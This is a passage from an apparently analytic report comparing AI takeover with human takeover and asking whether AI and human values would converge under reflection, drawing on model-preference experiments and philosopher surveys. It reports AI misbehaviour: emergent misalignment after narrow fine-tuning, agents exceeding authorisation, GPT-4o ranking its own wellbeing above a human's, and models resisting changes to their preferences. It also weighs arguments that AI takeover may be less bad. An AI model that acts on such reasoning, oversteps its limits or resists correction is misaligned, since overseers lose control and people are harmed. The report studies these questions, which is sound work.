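If the correlation between disobedience and bad values is the same for humans and AIs, the AI is the worse ruler only when that correlation is above about 0.66. But the correlation may well be higher for humans. Davidson expects a human who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people), so disobedience and bad values would go together. He also thinks humans are more likely to be vengeful or sadistic. If the correlation is 0.5 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the human averages −0.8 and the AI 0.1.

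On the other side, he mentions that ruthless people often behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and that a ruler with total security and limitless wealth has less need to. He also thinks competence matters, because an AI able to take over would probably be too intelligent to make extremely harmful errors, for example in handling threats. A human ruler could avoid the same errors if he was willing to follow his AI's advice.

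Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he presents the argument as a rough research note. A commenter on his essay concluded from the same arguments, with a good deal of uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better. The example shows how both could accept the arguments and still reach different conclusions if they disagree about the width of the AI curve or the size of the correlation. Nobody has measured either.

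### Misgeneralized goals

Davidson doubts that the AI curve is as wide as his graph suggests, because he doesn't expect AI systems to care about anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts, which both humans and AIs pick up. Since developers will try hard to make AI systems care about good things, he expects them largely to succeed. He considers the objection that learning more about the world can overturn a mind's concepts. For example, people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, although they also loved friendship, stories and food. But humans who stayed in power would go through such changes too.

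A critic of Davidson's claim replied that the history of machine learning is evidence against it, because reinforcement learning systems routinely learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Another commenter objected that this doesn't contradict Davidson, who had claimed that we could describe an AI's goals in human terms, not that they would be the goals we chose. For example, one system meant to identify tumours learned the wrong but familiar goal of identifying rulers, presumably because the pictures of tumours often had a ruler in them.

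The same commenter did see some evidence against Davidson elsewhere. When researchers describe in words what one part of a network does, and replace that part with something that follows the description, the network often stops working properly. Its concepts may therefore match ours less well than Davidson supposes. The critic accepted the objection but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe, while admitting they had no strong evidence for this.

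### Human concepts without human concerns

Even if an AI's concepts matched ours perfectly, it might not care about the same things. In a discussion of *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, one commenter distinguishes understanding a value from having it. A paperclip maximiser could know exactly what we value and ignore it, just as we can understand its goal without sharing it. A language model has to know a lot about love, fairness and grief to predict what people will write about them, but that knowledge doesn't establish that it shares our values.

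Human-like concepts could still make good values easier to instil. *Success without dignity*, written when developers used very little reinforcement learning, counted them among the reasons for hope. If an AI already has a concept of kindness, training only has to make the AI care about it. But human writing also teaches an AI the concept of what an examiner wants to hear. Once they understand that they are in training, an AI that cares about kindness and one that cares about passing the test may behave identically, so training would reward them equally.

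An AI could also share our concerns very slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that human data might leave AI systems caring about us roughly as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took almost none of our resources. Concern this slight could keep everyone alive, as Greenblatt pointed out, but still leave v_A close to zero.

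The critic who raised goal misgeneralization also thinks a human ruler would have a reason to keep the rest of us alive. Once people have enough to eat, the critic says, they mostly want other people to love, admire or fear them, and a ruler can't have that if everyone else is dead. An opponent replies that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, whereas a dictator with advanced AI wouldn't need it and might find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. It is hard to say whether such companions would satisfy him, since nobody has ever had that much power.

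### Training on results

Davidson's second reason to expect good AI values is that developers reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest. He admits that this may be too optimistic about future systems, which will probably spend most of their training on tasks with automatic scoring. He expects systems with at least some training in kindness to waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value. An AI that works in counselling or education would get more of this training than one that works in logistics or research. Developers could narrow the difference by training an engineering AI in a simulated company, where its score depends partly on how it treats its colleagues and customers.

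The commenter evhub thinks Davidson's argument would be right if developers kept to pre-training with a small amount of human feedback. But evhub expects them to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, and thinks this makes alignment much harder. Someone replied that harder alignment makes a takeover more likely, which isn't the same as making it worse. In evhub's view, it does both. Another commenter agrees that rewarding results makes alignment harder, but thinks developers can still control an AI's values by controlling its training data.

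This exchange shows a problem with treating disobedience and bad values separately. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. AI systems take over in 10 per cent of easy worlds and 60 per cent of hard ones, and have good values in 70 per cent of easy worlds and 10 per cent of hard ones. Suppose also that within each kind of world, whether an AI takes over is independent of its values. A typical AI then has a 40 per cent chance of having good values. But six out of seven takeovers happen in hard worlds, so an AI that has taken over has only about a 19 per cent chance of having good values. Even if Davidson is right that obedience and good values fail for different reasons, a takeover would still be evidence that the AI lacks both.

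One commenter points out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment narrowly fails with worlds where it narrowly succeeds. An AI that takes over after alignment narrowly fails is more likely to have kept some human values, so v_A would be higher in the cases that alignment work could change than in AI takeovers generally.

How much this bad news matters depends on how close to the boundary a typical mind starts. In the one-dimensional model, 84 per cent of humans and 60 per cent of AIs end at 1. If those who seize power start 0.1 lower on average than the rest of their kind, their average is at the boundary, and humans and AIs both have a 50 per cent chance of ending at 1. If they start 0.2 lower, the chance is 16 per cent for humans and 40 per cent for AIs. Humans have the advantage in the model because their values vary less. Once their average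 is on the wrong side of the boundary, that lower variation leaves fewer humans than AIs on the right side.

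## Experiments and observations on the values of AI models

No AI system has yet ruled people, so researchers study the values of existing models. Some studies record stated values, usually by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers, and others observe its behaviour on a task. A few examine how its values change when it reasons for longer, argues with another model or rewrites its own instructions. Only evidence of change bears directly on convergence, because convergence is a claim about where reflection leads. Stated values and behaviour can still provide some evidence of the values AI systems start with.

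### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They put the options in both orders, in case a model simply favoured option A. They then gave each outcome x a score that follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On this model, the AI picks x over y with probability

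Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of scores predicts most of an AI's choices, its preferences fit a single ranking.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest, these cycles occurred in under 1 per cent of the triples sampled. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, though their evidence consists almost entirely of stated preferences.

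Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit scores to a fixed set of choices. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. For example, if it prefers a modest gain in personal freedom to some other outcome, it should also prefer a larger gain in freedom to that outcome.

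Across 16 model configurations, only about 60 per cent of these seven-step sequences rose or stayed level at every step. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They didn't apply that judgement consistently elsewhere. Larger models weren't clearly better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4.

The test is harsh because a single small dip counts as failure, even when the sequence rises overall, as most did. But it is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80 per cent, but its choices changed notably little from the worst version to the best, so it may have passed partly by not responding to the differences.

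Current models' preferences therefore seem to have a general direction but not much precision, so small details could affect where reflection would take them.

### Agreement between models

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another more, including across developers. They call this "utility convergence", but this report is about convergence under reflection, and none of the models had reflected. The researchers suspect the cause is overlapping pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns. If so, the models agree because of the data they share, much as two students might give the same wrong answer because they used the same textbook.

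Models can also become more like one another without becoming more like humans. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models from 11 companies picked out of texts with those that human readers picked. The median agreement score between two models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 between human readers. A typical pair of models from 2024 scored 0.056, and a typical pair from 2026 scored 0.178. But no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Choosing sentences is quite different from making moral judgements, so this result is only suggestive.

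How alike models seem depends heavily on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that models give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. The original researchers treated a similarity score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, which looked remarkable because answers to different questions typically scored about 0.11. But two different ideas given in answer to the same question score 0.70 to 0.72. The models do resemble one another, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

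Models differ when a request forces them to put one value ahead of another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 such scenarios. Models from different developers had systematically different priorities. Where models disagreed most, they also broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, partly because those rules were vague or contradicted each other. This evidence about behaviour suggests that some of the agreement in easier cases comes from developers writing similar rules. A ruler deciding what to do with a galaxy would face mostly hard trade-offs and have no written rules to follow.

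### Whether today's models are kind

Some evidence supports Davidson's claim that the chatbots of early 2025 already behaved better than the average person. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models had strong preferences against gaining power by force.

The same study contains much less reassuring results. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly. I wouldn't treat ten to one as a fixed ratio, because the calculation assumes that a model's preferences change smoothly with quantity, and Ajayi and colleagues found that models often fail a similar test of consistency.

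Real conversations should be better evidence of how a model behaves. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) presents a hierarchy of the values that appear in them. But being helpful in these conversations doesn't establish that a model has good values, because a chatbot that cared only about pleasing people would also be helpful.

Good behaviour can also be easy to undo. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. The model gave no misaligned answers in the test before fine-tuning on risky financial data, but gave them 41 per cent of the time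 afterwards. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty reduced the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict where it will be worst. The damage may also be partly reversible. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the models' assessments of themselves shifted again after further training realigned them.

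These results weaken Davidson's argument that an AI could seize power and still be fairly benevolent. Emergent misalignment suggests that bad traits tend to occur together, which is a reason to expect a stronger correlation between disobedience and bad values in AI.

In 2026 AI developers also disclosed incidents in which agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what people had authorised. This behaviour counts against the claim that today's models are reliably kind, but it is weaker evidence of malice. An agent that pursues its task with little regard for whose computer it is using could do a great deal of harm without meaning any. Davidson predicted something close to this for systems trained mainly on automatically scored tasks.

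Good results in a developer's own safety tests are consistent with such incidents. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly describe behaviour in tests that the developer chose, and a model can be considerate in conversation but careless during a long task. Davidson's claim about chatbots may well be right and still be a poor guide to how agents capable of a takeover would behave.

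### Longer reasoning

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, so researchers can compare the same model with and without extra reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues did this for six models. The table gives the percentage of seven-step sequences that never decreased.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 59 |
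| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 80 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72 | 74 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80 | 71 |

Reasoning improved consistency most in the models that were least consistent without it, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The gains were smallest on some of the subjects that divide people. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 56 to 90 per cent on questions about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on questions about religion. Greater consistency also needn't bring agreement, as Sobel pointed out in reply to Smith.

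*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) directly measured how much five models from different developers agreed about 100 moral scenarios, first with little or no reasoning and then with more. This tests change under reflection, though only a brief kind. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, overall agreement was 0.78 with little or no reasoning and 0.79 with more.

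The models initially disagreed about 21 of the scenarios. On these, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Agreement improved in ten scenarios, worsened in four and stayed the same in seven. Madur warns that this apparent small shift towards consensus isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Part of the increase may also be due to selection. Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so a second measurement would probably find more agreement even if reasoning had no effect. In the other 79 scenarios, the models had all agreed at first, so agreement could only fall.

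The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Both are far less than the millions of years of thought that Forethought imagines. In all five models, reasoning changed the moral theory that the model cited more often than it changed the verdict. We would expect this if the models sometimes found new justifications for conclusions they already held.

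Reasoning may not improve conduct either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), every model except Gemini 3 Flash acted slightly less in line with its values when it deliberated first. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue better through a tournament in which it judged its own moral arguments, and concludes that such training can increase consistency without improving moral judgement.

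### Debates and long conversations

Models may need to debate each other for their moral judgments to converge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates of up to four rounds between pairs of older models. They discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 eventually agreed in about 91 per cent of cases, and Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 88 per cent.

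The models changed their verdicts through argument, but GPT's opponents did nearly all the changing. Claude changed its first verdict in 28 per cent of dilemmas when debating GPT, while GPT changed its own in 3 per cent. When GPT debated Gemini, Gemini changed its verdict in 41 per cent and GPT in fewer than 1 per cent. GPT's first verdicts were also the most lenient, clearing the person who asked in about four cases out of five. It seems more likely that GPT was resistant to changing its verdicts than that it had better arguments nearly every time. If so, the final agreement depended on which models took part.

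Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that captures its content and style. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the final replies fell in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each model talked to itself. The figure ranged from 68 per cent for one pair of OpenAI models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

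Much of this movement was in style. Claude Haiku's partners, for instance, tended to pick up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their opinions after every turn and found no general convergence. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards the middle, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

The best-known example of conversations with a predictable end comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that in over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging little more than symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. The warmth may have built up because each copy returned a slightly intensified version of its partner's, like feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. This is a more mundane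 explanation than that the copies had discovered something about what is valuable.

Models from different developers can also describe their inner lives in similar ways. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found this in GPT, Claude and Gemini models after prompts that kept directing each model's attention back to itself. If the reports were accurate, they would be relevant to the hope that valuable experiences will lead minds to agree. But all these models were trained on human writing about meditation and consciousness, and could have learned from it how such reports usually sound.

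### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to observing models revise their values. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. They could write new instructions, test them on a copy, and either keep revising or stop. The task was to become better in some runs and happier in others, and the rest had no goal. Each model had nine runs, for a total of 54.

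Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs. No model adopted a value favoring deception, power-seeking or harm. One run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with instructions that read, in full: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

The shared values were already in the first set of instructions each model wrote, so the many rounds of revision didn't produce this apparent convergence. Differences between the models also persisted. Two final prompts by the same model shared 59 per cent of their value terms on average, compared with 48 per cent for prompts by different models. Stroganov could question five of the original models without any rewriting, and each one's final values were closer to its own original answers than to those of any other model.

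The process was also often poor reflection. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its instructions 101 times without deciding to stop, and announced improvements as it did so. Stroganov tested 20 of these rewrites by having a judge compare answers from before and after each one, without knowing which was which. The judge could not reliably tell the answers apart for any rewrite. The study measured the content of the instructions and largely left open whether the models would have acted on them.

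Because every run started from a blank page, the study can't show whether models with different initial values would converge. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using coding agents that were given different values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could revise those values as they worked, the differences between their scores on one programming benchmark shrank roughly threefold. But agents can write equally good programs and still have different values, so similar scores don't show that their values converged.

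### A test with different starting values

A better experiment would give copies of a model conflicting values and test whether reflection makes those values converge. Researchers could fine-tune one copy to care equally about everyone, another to put one nation first, a third to preserve wilderness and a fourth to glorify a single ruler. Each copy would then look for a reflective equilibrium, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes as the result of revising one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they no longer conflict. After each round, the researchers would train the copy on its revised judgements, so that reflection changed the model itself and not only its instructions. They would measure disagreement between the copies before and after reflection, using choices the copies hadn't seen and practical tasks that didn't look like tests.

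A fall in disagreement could easily be misleading, because further training of any kind might wear away the values that the researchers had added and return every copy to the original model. To detect this, the researchers could also give the copies conflicting tastes, such as different favourite colours, which good reflection would give them no reason to change, and conflicting factual beliefs, which good reflection should correct.

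Suppose that copies initially disagree on 40 per cent of questions of each kind, and that after reflection they disagree on 30 per cent of questions about tastes (T) and 8 per cent of questions about facts (F). If V is the share of questions about values on which they disagree after reflection, then (T − V)/(T − F) is 0 if values behave like tastes and 1 if they behave like facts.

| Disagreement about values after reflection | Score |
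|---|---|
| 28% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.45 |
| 12% | 0.82 |

In the first row, disagreement about values has fallen by nearly a third, but disagreement about favourite colours would have fallen almost as much.

Even a high score could come from shared training data, because arguments for impartial concern may be more common in it. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with models trained on very different text. If copies of the same model agreed but different models did not, the training text would probably explain the difference. Broad convergence would become more plausible if all the models reached the same values, though they would all still have learned from humans.

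The experiment could also look for boundaries between basins of attraction. Researchers could mix the training examples for two sets of values in different proportions, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, then train a copy of the model on each mixture and let it reflect. If copies trained on mixtures with up to 60 per cent of one set ended with the same values, and copies trained on 70 per cent or more ended with a different set, the boundary would lie between 60 and 70 per cent. That would give a first idea of how precise an AI's training has to be.

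One version of the experiment should let the copies refuse to reflect, since nobody could force an AI that had seized power to reflect. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less inclined to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed, so refusals might be common. If the copies converged when they had to reflect but mostly declined when they had a choice, v_A could be low even under broad convergence.

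## Surveys, history and experiments on human agreement

People have argued about ethics for thousands of years, which is far more reflection than any language model has done. Broad and human-only convergence both imply that human values would come together if people reflected well enough. If that is right, we might see some sign of it among people who reflect for a living, or in how the moral views of whole societies have changed.

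### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) compares the two surveys that give the best picture of what academic philosophers believe. The 2009 survey had 30 questions, and its main results come from 931 philosophers at 99 departments in Europe, North America and Australasia. The 2020 survey had 100 questions. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to reply, but correcting for this changes the results on ethical theory by at most about two percentage points.

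Three kinds of theory dominate academic ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism, and some chose more than one. Two philosophers picked at random from those who chose exactly one of these theories would favour the same one 34 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the theories had equal support.

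Philosophers agree more about whether moral truths exist, with 62 per cent favouring moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. But realists can still disagree completely about what those truths are.

Bourget and Chalmers looked at how views had changed by comparing similar departments in both years and by tracking the people who answered both surveys. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose only the view named.

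| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other answers on ethical theory | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

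After eleven more years of argument, no theory was closer to general acceptance. The share of "other" answers grew, perhaps partly because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views at once. Across the whole survey, people who answered twice mostly gave much the same answers both times.

This is a problem for human-only convergence in particular, because these philosophers share much more than human psychology. Four in five describe themselves as analytic philosophers, and more than half work in the United States. They have read many of the same books, and part of their job is to criticise one another's arguments. If careful thought made humans agree, they should be among the first to agree. Specialists in ethical theory are not close to a consensus either. Excluding "other" answers, 49 per cent of them favour deontology, compared with 37 per cent of other philosophers.

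Supporters of broad convergence have an easier reply. They can say that decisive arguments or experiences exist but are beyond present human abilities, so nobody should expect philosophers to have converged yet.

Philosophers agree more about practical questions than about theories. In 2020, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first trimester permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. But a ruler deciding how to settle a galaxy would need to know what makes a life go well, and philosophers agree less about that. About 53 per cent favoured an "objective list" theory, which says that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, though these philosophers might disagree widely about what belongs on the list. Another 19 per cent thought that well-being consists in getting what one wants, and 13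 per cent that it depends only on one's experiences.

### Reasons to discount the split

Derek Parfit argued at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage, because belief in God had long prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. If he was right, the eleven years between surveys are far too few for us to learn much from them. Neither agreement nor disagreement in so young a subject would be strong evidence about whether moral views will converge.

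Parfit later argued that the disagreement is shallower than it looks. In *On What Matters* (2011) he concluded that the best versions of Kant's ethics, contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and consequentialism all support the same principles. He described their defenders as climbing the same mountain on different sides. On this view, a survey of which tradition each philosopher favors would greatly exaggerate how far apart their views will end up.

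Parfit had to choose his versions carefully to get this result. In the consequentialism he used, people should follow the rules that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Many consequentialists reject this version because they think people should sometimes break such a rule to do more good. His three traditions don't include virtue ethics, the most popular answer in 2020. And principles for how people should treat one another may be of very little help in deciding whether to fill a galaxy with serenity or ecstasy.

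Another reply is that the profession selects for disagreement. A young philosopher can publish a new objection to consequentialism but has nothing to write if she finds the existing arguments convincing. Bourget and Chalmers also needed questions that suited multiple choice, and asking philosophers whether slavery is wrong would have little point. Their survey therefore leaves out most of what philosophers agree on.

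People may also choose their specialities because of views they already hold. Leaving out "other" answers, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the subject than that the arguments for God are much more persuasive to those who study them closely. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell from their data which way the influence runs. It is similarly unclear whether the specialists' preference for deontology came from their studies or preceded them.

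A third reply is that much moral disagreement is really about facts. This is more convincing for politics than for ethical theory. In 2020, 48 per cent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, 26 per cent rejected only meat, and 18 per cent rejected both. Some of that dispute might disappear if everyone knew which animals are conscious. Philosophers disagree about that too, with 65 per cent accepting that some fish are conscious but only 35 per cent accepting that some flies are. It is much harder to think of a fact that would settle whether killing one person to save five is wrong.

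The strongest reply is that humans are not very good at reflection. Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes on this point, compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy. Philosophers' answers to a question about physics make this more plausible. In 2020, 22 per cent of those who answered favoured a hidden-variables interpretation of quantum mechanics, 19 per cent many worlds, 17 per cent collapse and 13 per cent an epistemic interpretation. There is presumably a fact about what the physical world is like, yet philosophers are split almost as evenly over it as over ethics. So philosophers can be evenly split on a question even if there is an answer that better-informed and cleverer people would all accept. However, physicists may eventually find new evidence about quantum mechanics, and nobody knows what the equivalent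 would be in ethics.

### How far the split should change our minds

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference these replies make. Suppose, as an illustration, that we begin with a 50 per cent credence that human values would converge under idealized reflection. We think philosophers would still disagree today with probability 0.6 if this is true, and 0.95 if it is false. Having seen that they do disagree, our credence in convergence should be

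(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.3 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39.

The disagreement lowers our credence from 50 to 39 per cent. The result depends mostly on the 0.6, and the replies above give us reasons to raise that figure.

| Chance of disagreement today if humans would converge | Credence in convergence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 49% |

The comparison with quantum mechanics suggests that 0.6 is somewhat low. If clever people often stay divided over questions that have answers, we should largely expect continued disagreement about ethics whether or not ethical questions have answers. If we use 0.8 instead, the surveys lower our credence in convergence by only four percentage points.

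We can also divide the 50 per cent equally between broad and human-only convergence. Suppose that disagreement today has a probability of 0.7 under broad convergence, because the decisive arguments may be too hard for us, and 0.5 under human-only convergence. The average is still 0.6, so overall credence in convergence again falls to 39 per cent. Credence in broad convergence falls from 25 to 23 per cent, while credence in human-only convergence falls from 25 to 16 per cent. The surveys therefore reduce credence most in human-only convergence, the scenario with the largest value gap.

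Repeating the calculation for each survey would be a mistake, because once philosophers had disagreed in 2009, it was nearly certain that many of the same people, in the same profession, would still disagree in 2020. Counting both surveys would wrongly lower the credence to 29 per cent.

### How order and wording sway experts

Psychologists have some direct evidence that expert moral reflection is poor. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The order in which a person reads the two cases shouldn't affect what is right in either.

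The order in which moral cases are presented affects philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. A philosopher might well think she had judged the cases by that principle, when their order had influenced whether she accepted it.

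In the 2020 survey, among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 89 per cent of those who saw the trolley problem first would switch the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who saw the footbridge case first. (One of Bourget and Chalmers' tables swaps these figures, but their text and a more detailed table both support the order given here.) Nearly all of the difference came from people who wouldn't push the man. They were more reluctant to kill one person to save five by pulling a switch if they had just refused to do it by pushing.

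This order effect could also explain an apparent change of mind. Among people who answered both surveys, the largest shift on any question was away from switching the trolley. The share of definite answers in favour of switching fell from 92 per cent in 2009 to 86 per cent in 2020. But Bourget and Chalmers did not add the footbridge case until 2020. If half of these people saw the footbridge case first, the order effect alone would lower the share by about six points, enough to explain the whole fall.

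Yet the order of the questions explains very little of the disagreement between philosophers. Even if half the respondents saw each order, it would account for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in their answers to the trolley problem. Removing such accidents under ideal conditions would bring philosophers into agreement only if there were many more of them, or if others had much larger effects. There may well be many, and some, such as which teacher a student had or which book she read first, could matter far more than the order of two survey questions.

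In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more reflection would reduce bias in the judgments of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They randomly assigned half the participants to a reflection condition. Participants in this condition had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently.

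Some of the cases tested the effect of wording. In one, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about how many it would save, and the gamble when they read about how many would die, even though both wordings describe the same outcomes.

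Reflection didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics, and those who claimed expertise on these problems did no better than the rest. Participants who said they already had stable opinions were no less affected.

In a more recent experiment, Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more reason for optimism. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five kinds of bias. In one case, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers but towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved if he made the noise, and others that the fisherman would be killed. This wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Across all five cases, though, the wording did influence the philosophers. The effect looked smaller than it was for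 laypeople, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

None of these experiments comes close to idealized reflection. The longest compulsory pause was 15 seconds, and participants had nobody to argue with. Horvath and Wiegmann tested people's intuitive reactions, and the philosophers in the 2020 survey had at least 49 other questions to answer. Years of reflection might still remove a bias that a few seconds of thought does not.

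The experiments also measure bias, which is different from disagreement. Philosophers could become immune to the effects of order and wording and still divide evenly between three theories. A better test of convergence would recruit people with opposing values and randomly assign some of them to spend months studying and debating the arguments. The researchers would need to keep several debating groups apart, because members of a single group might agree just to get along. If the separate groups moved towards the same conclusions and the control group didn't, that would be good evidence that reflection makes people's values converge.

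### Values across countries

Philosophers are a tiny and unusual group, so surveys of the wider public are also useful. The World Values Survey has polled people in many countries on religion, family, politics and sexual ethics since 1981. According to Forethought, its results show that as countries industrialise, people tend to move from traditional towards secular values, and from prioritising survival towards prioritising self-expression. This trend might suggest that the world is slowly coming to agree.

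Countries' values have moved further apart. Among the 76 countries surveyed at least twice between 1981 and 2022, average answers diverged on 27 of the 40 values questions that appeared in every round. The spread of national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The main cause is a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The overall trend is modest and has slowed in recent rounds. Countries in the same region have become more alike.

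Some of this divergence may be temporary. Between 2000 and about 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half even though both became more accepting. A gap can widen for a while when two places are heading toward the same level at different speeds, so Hong Kong may still be on its way to Canada's current level.

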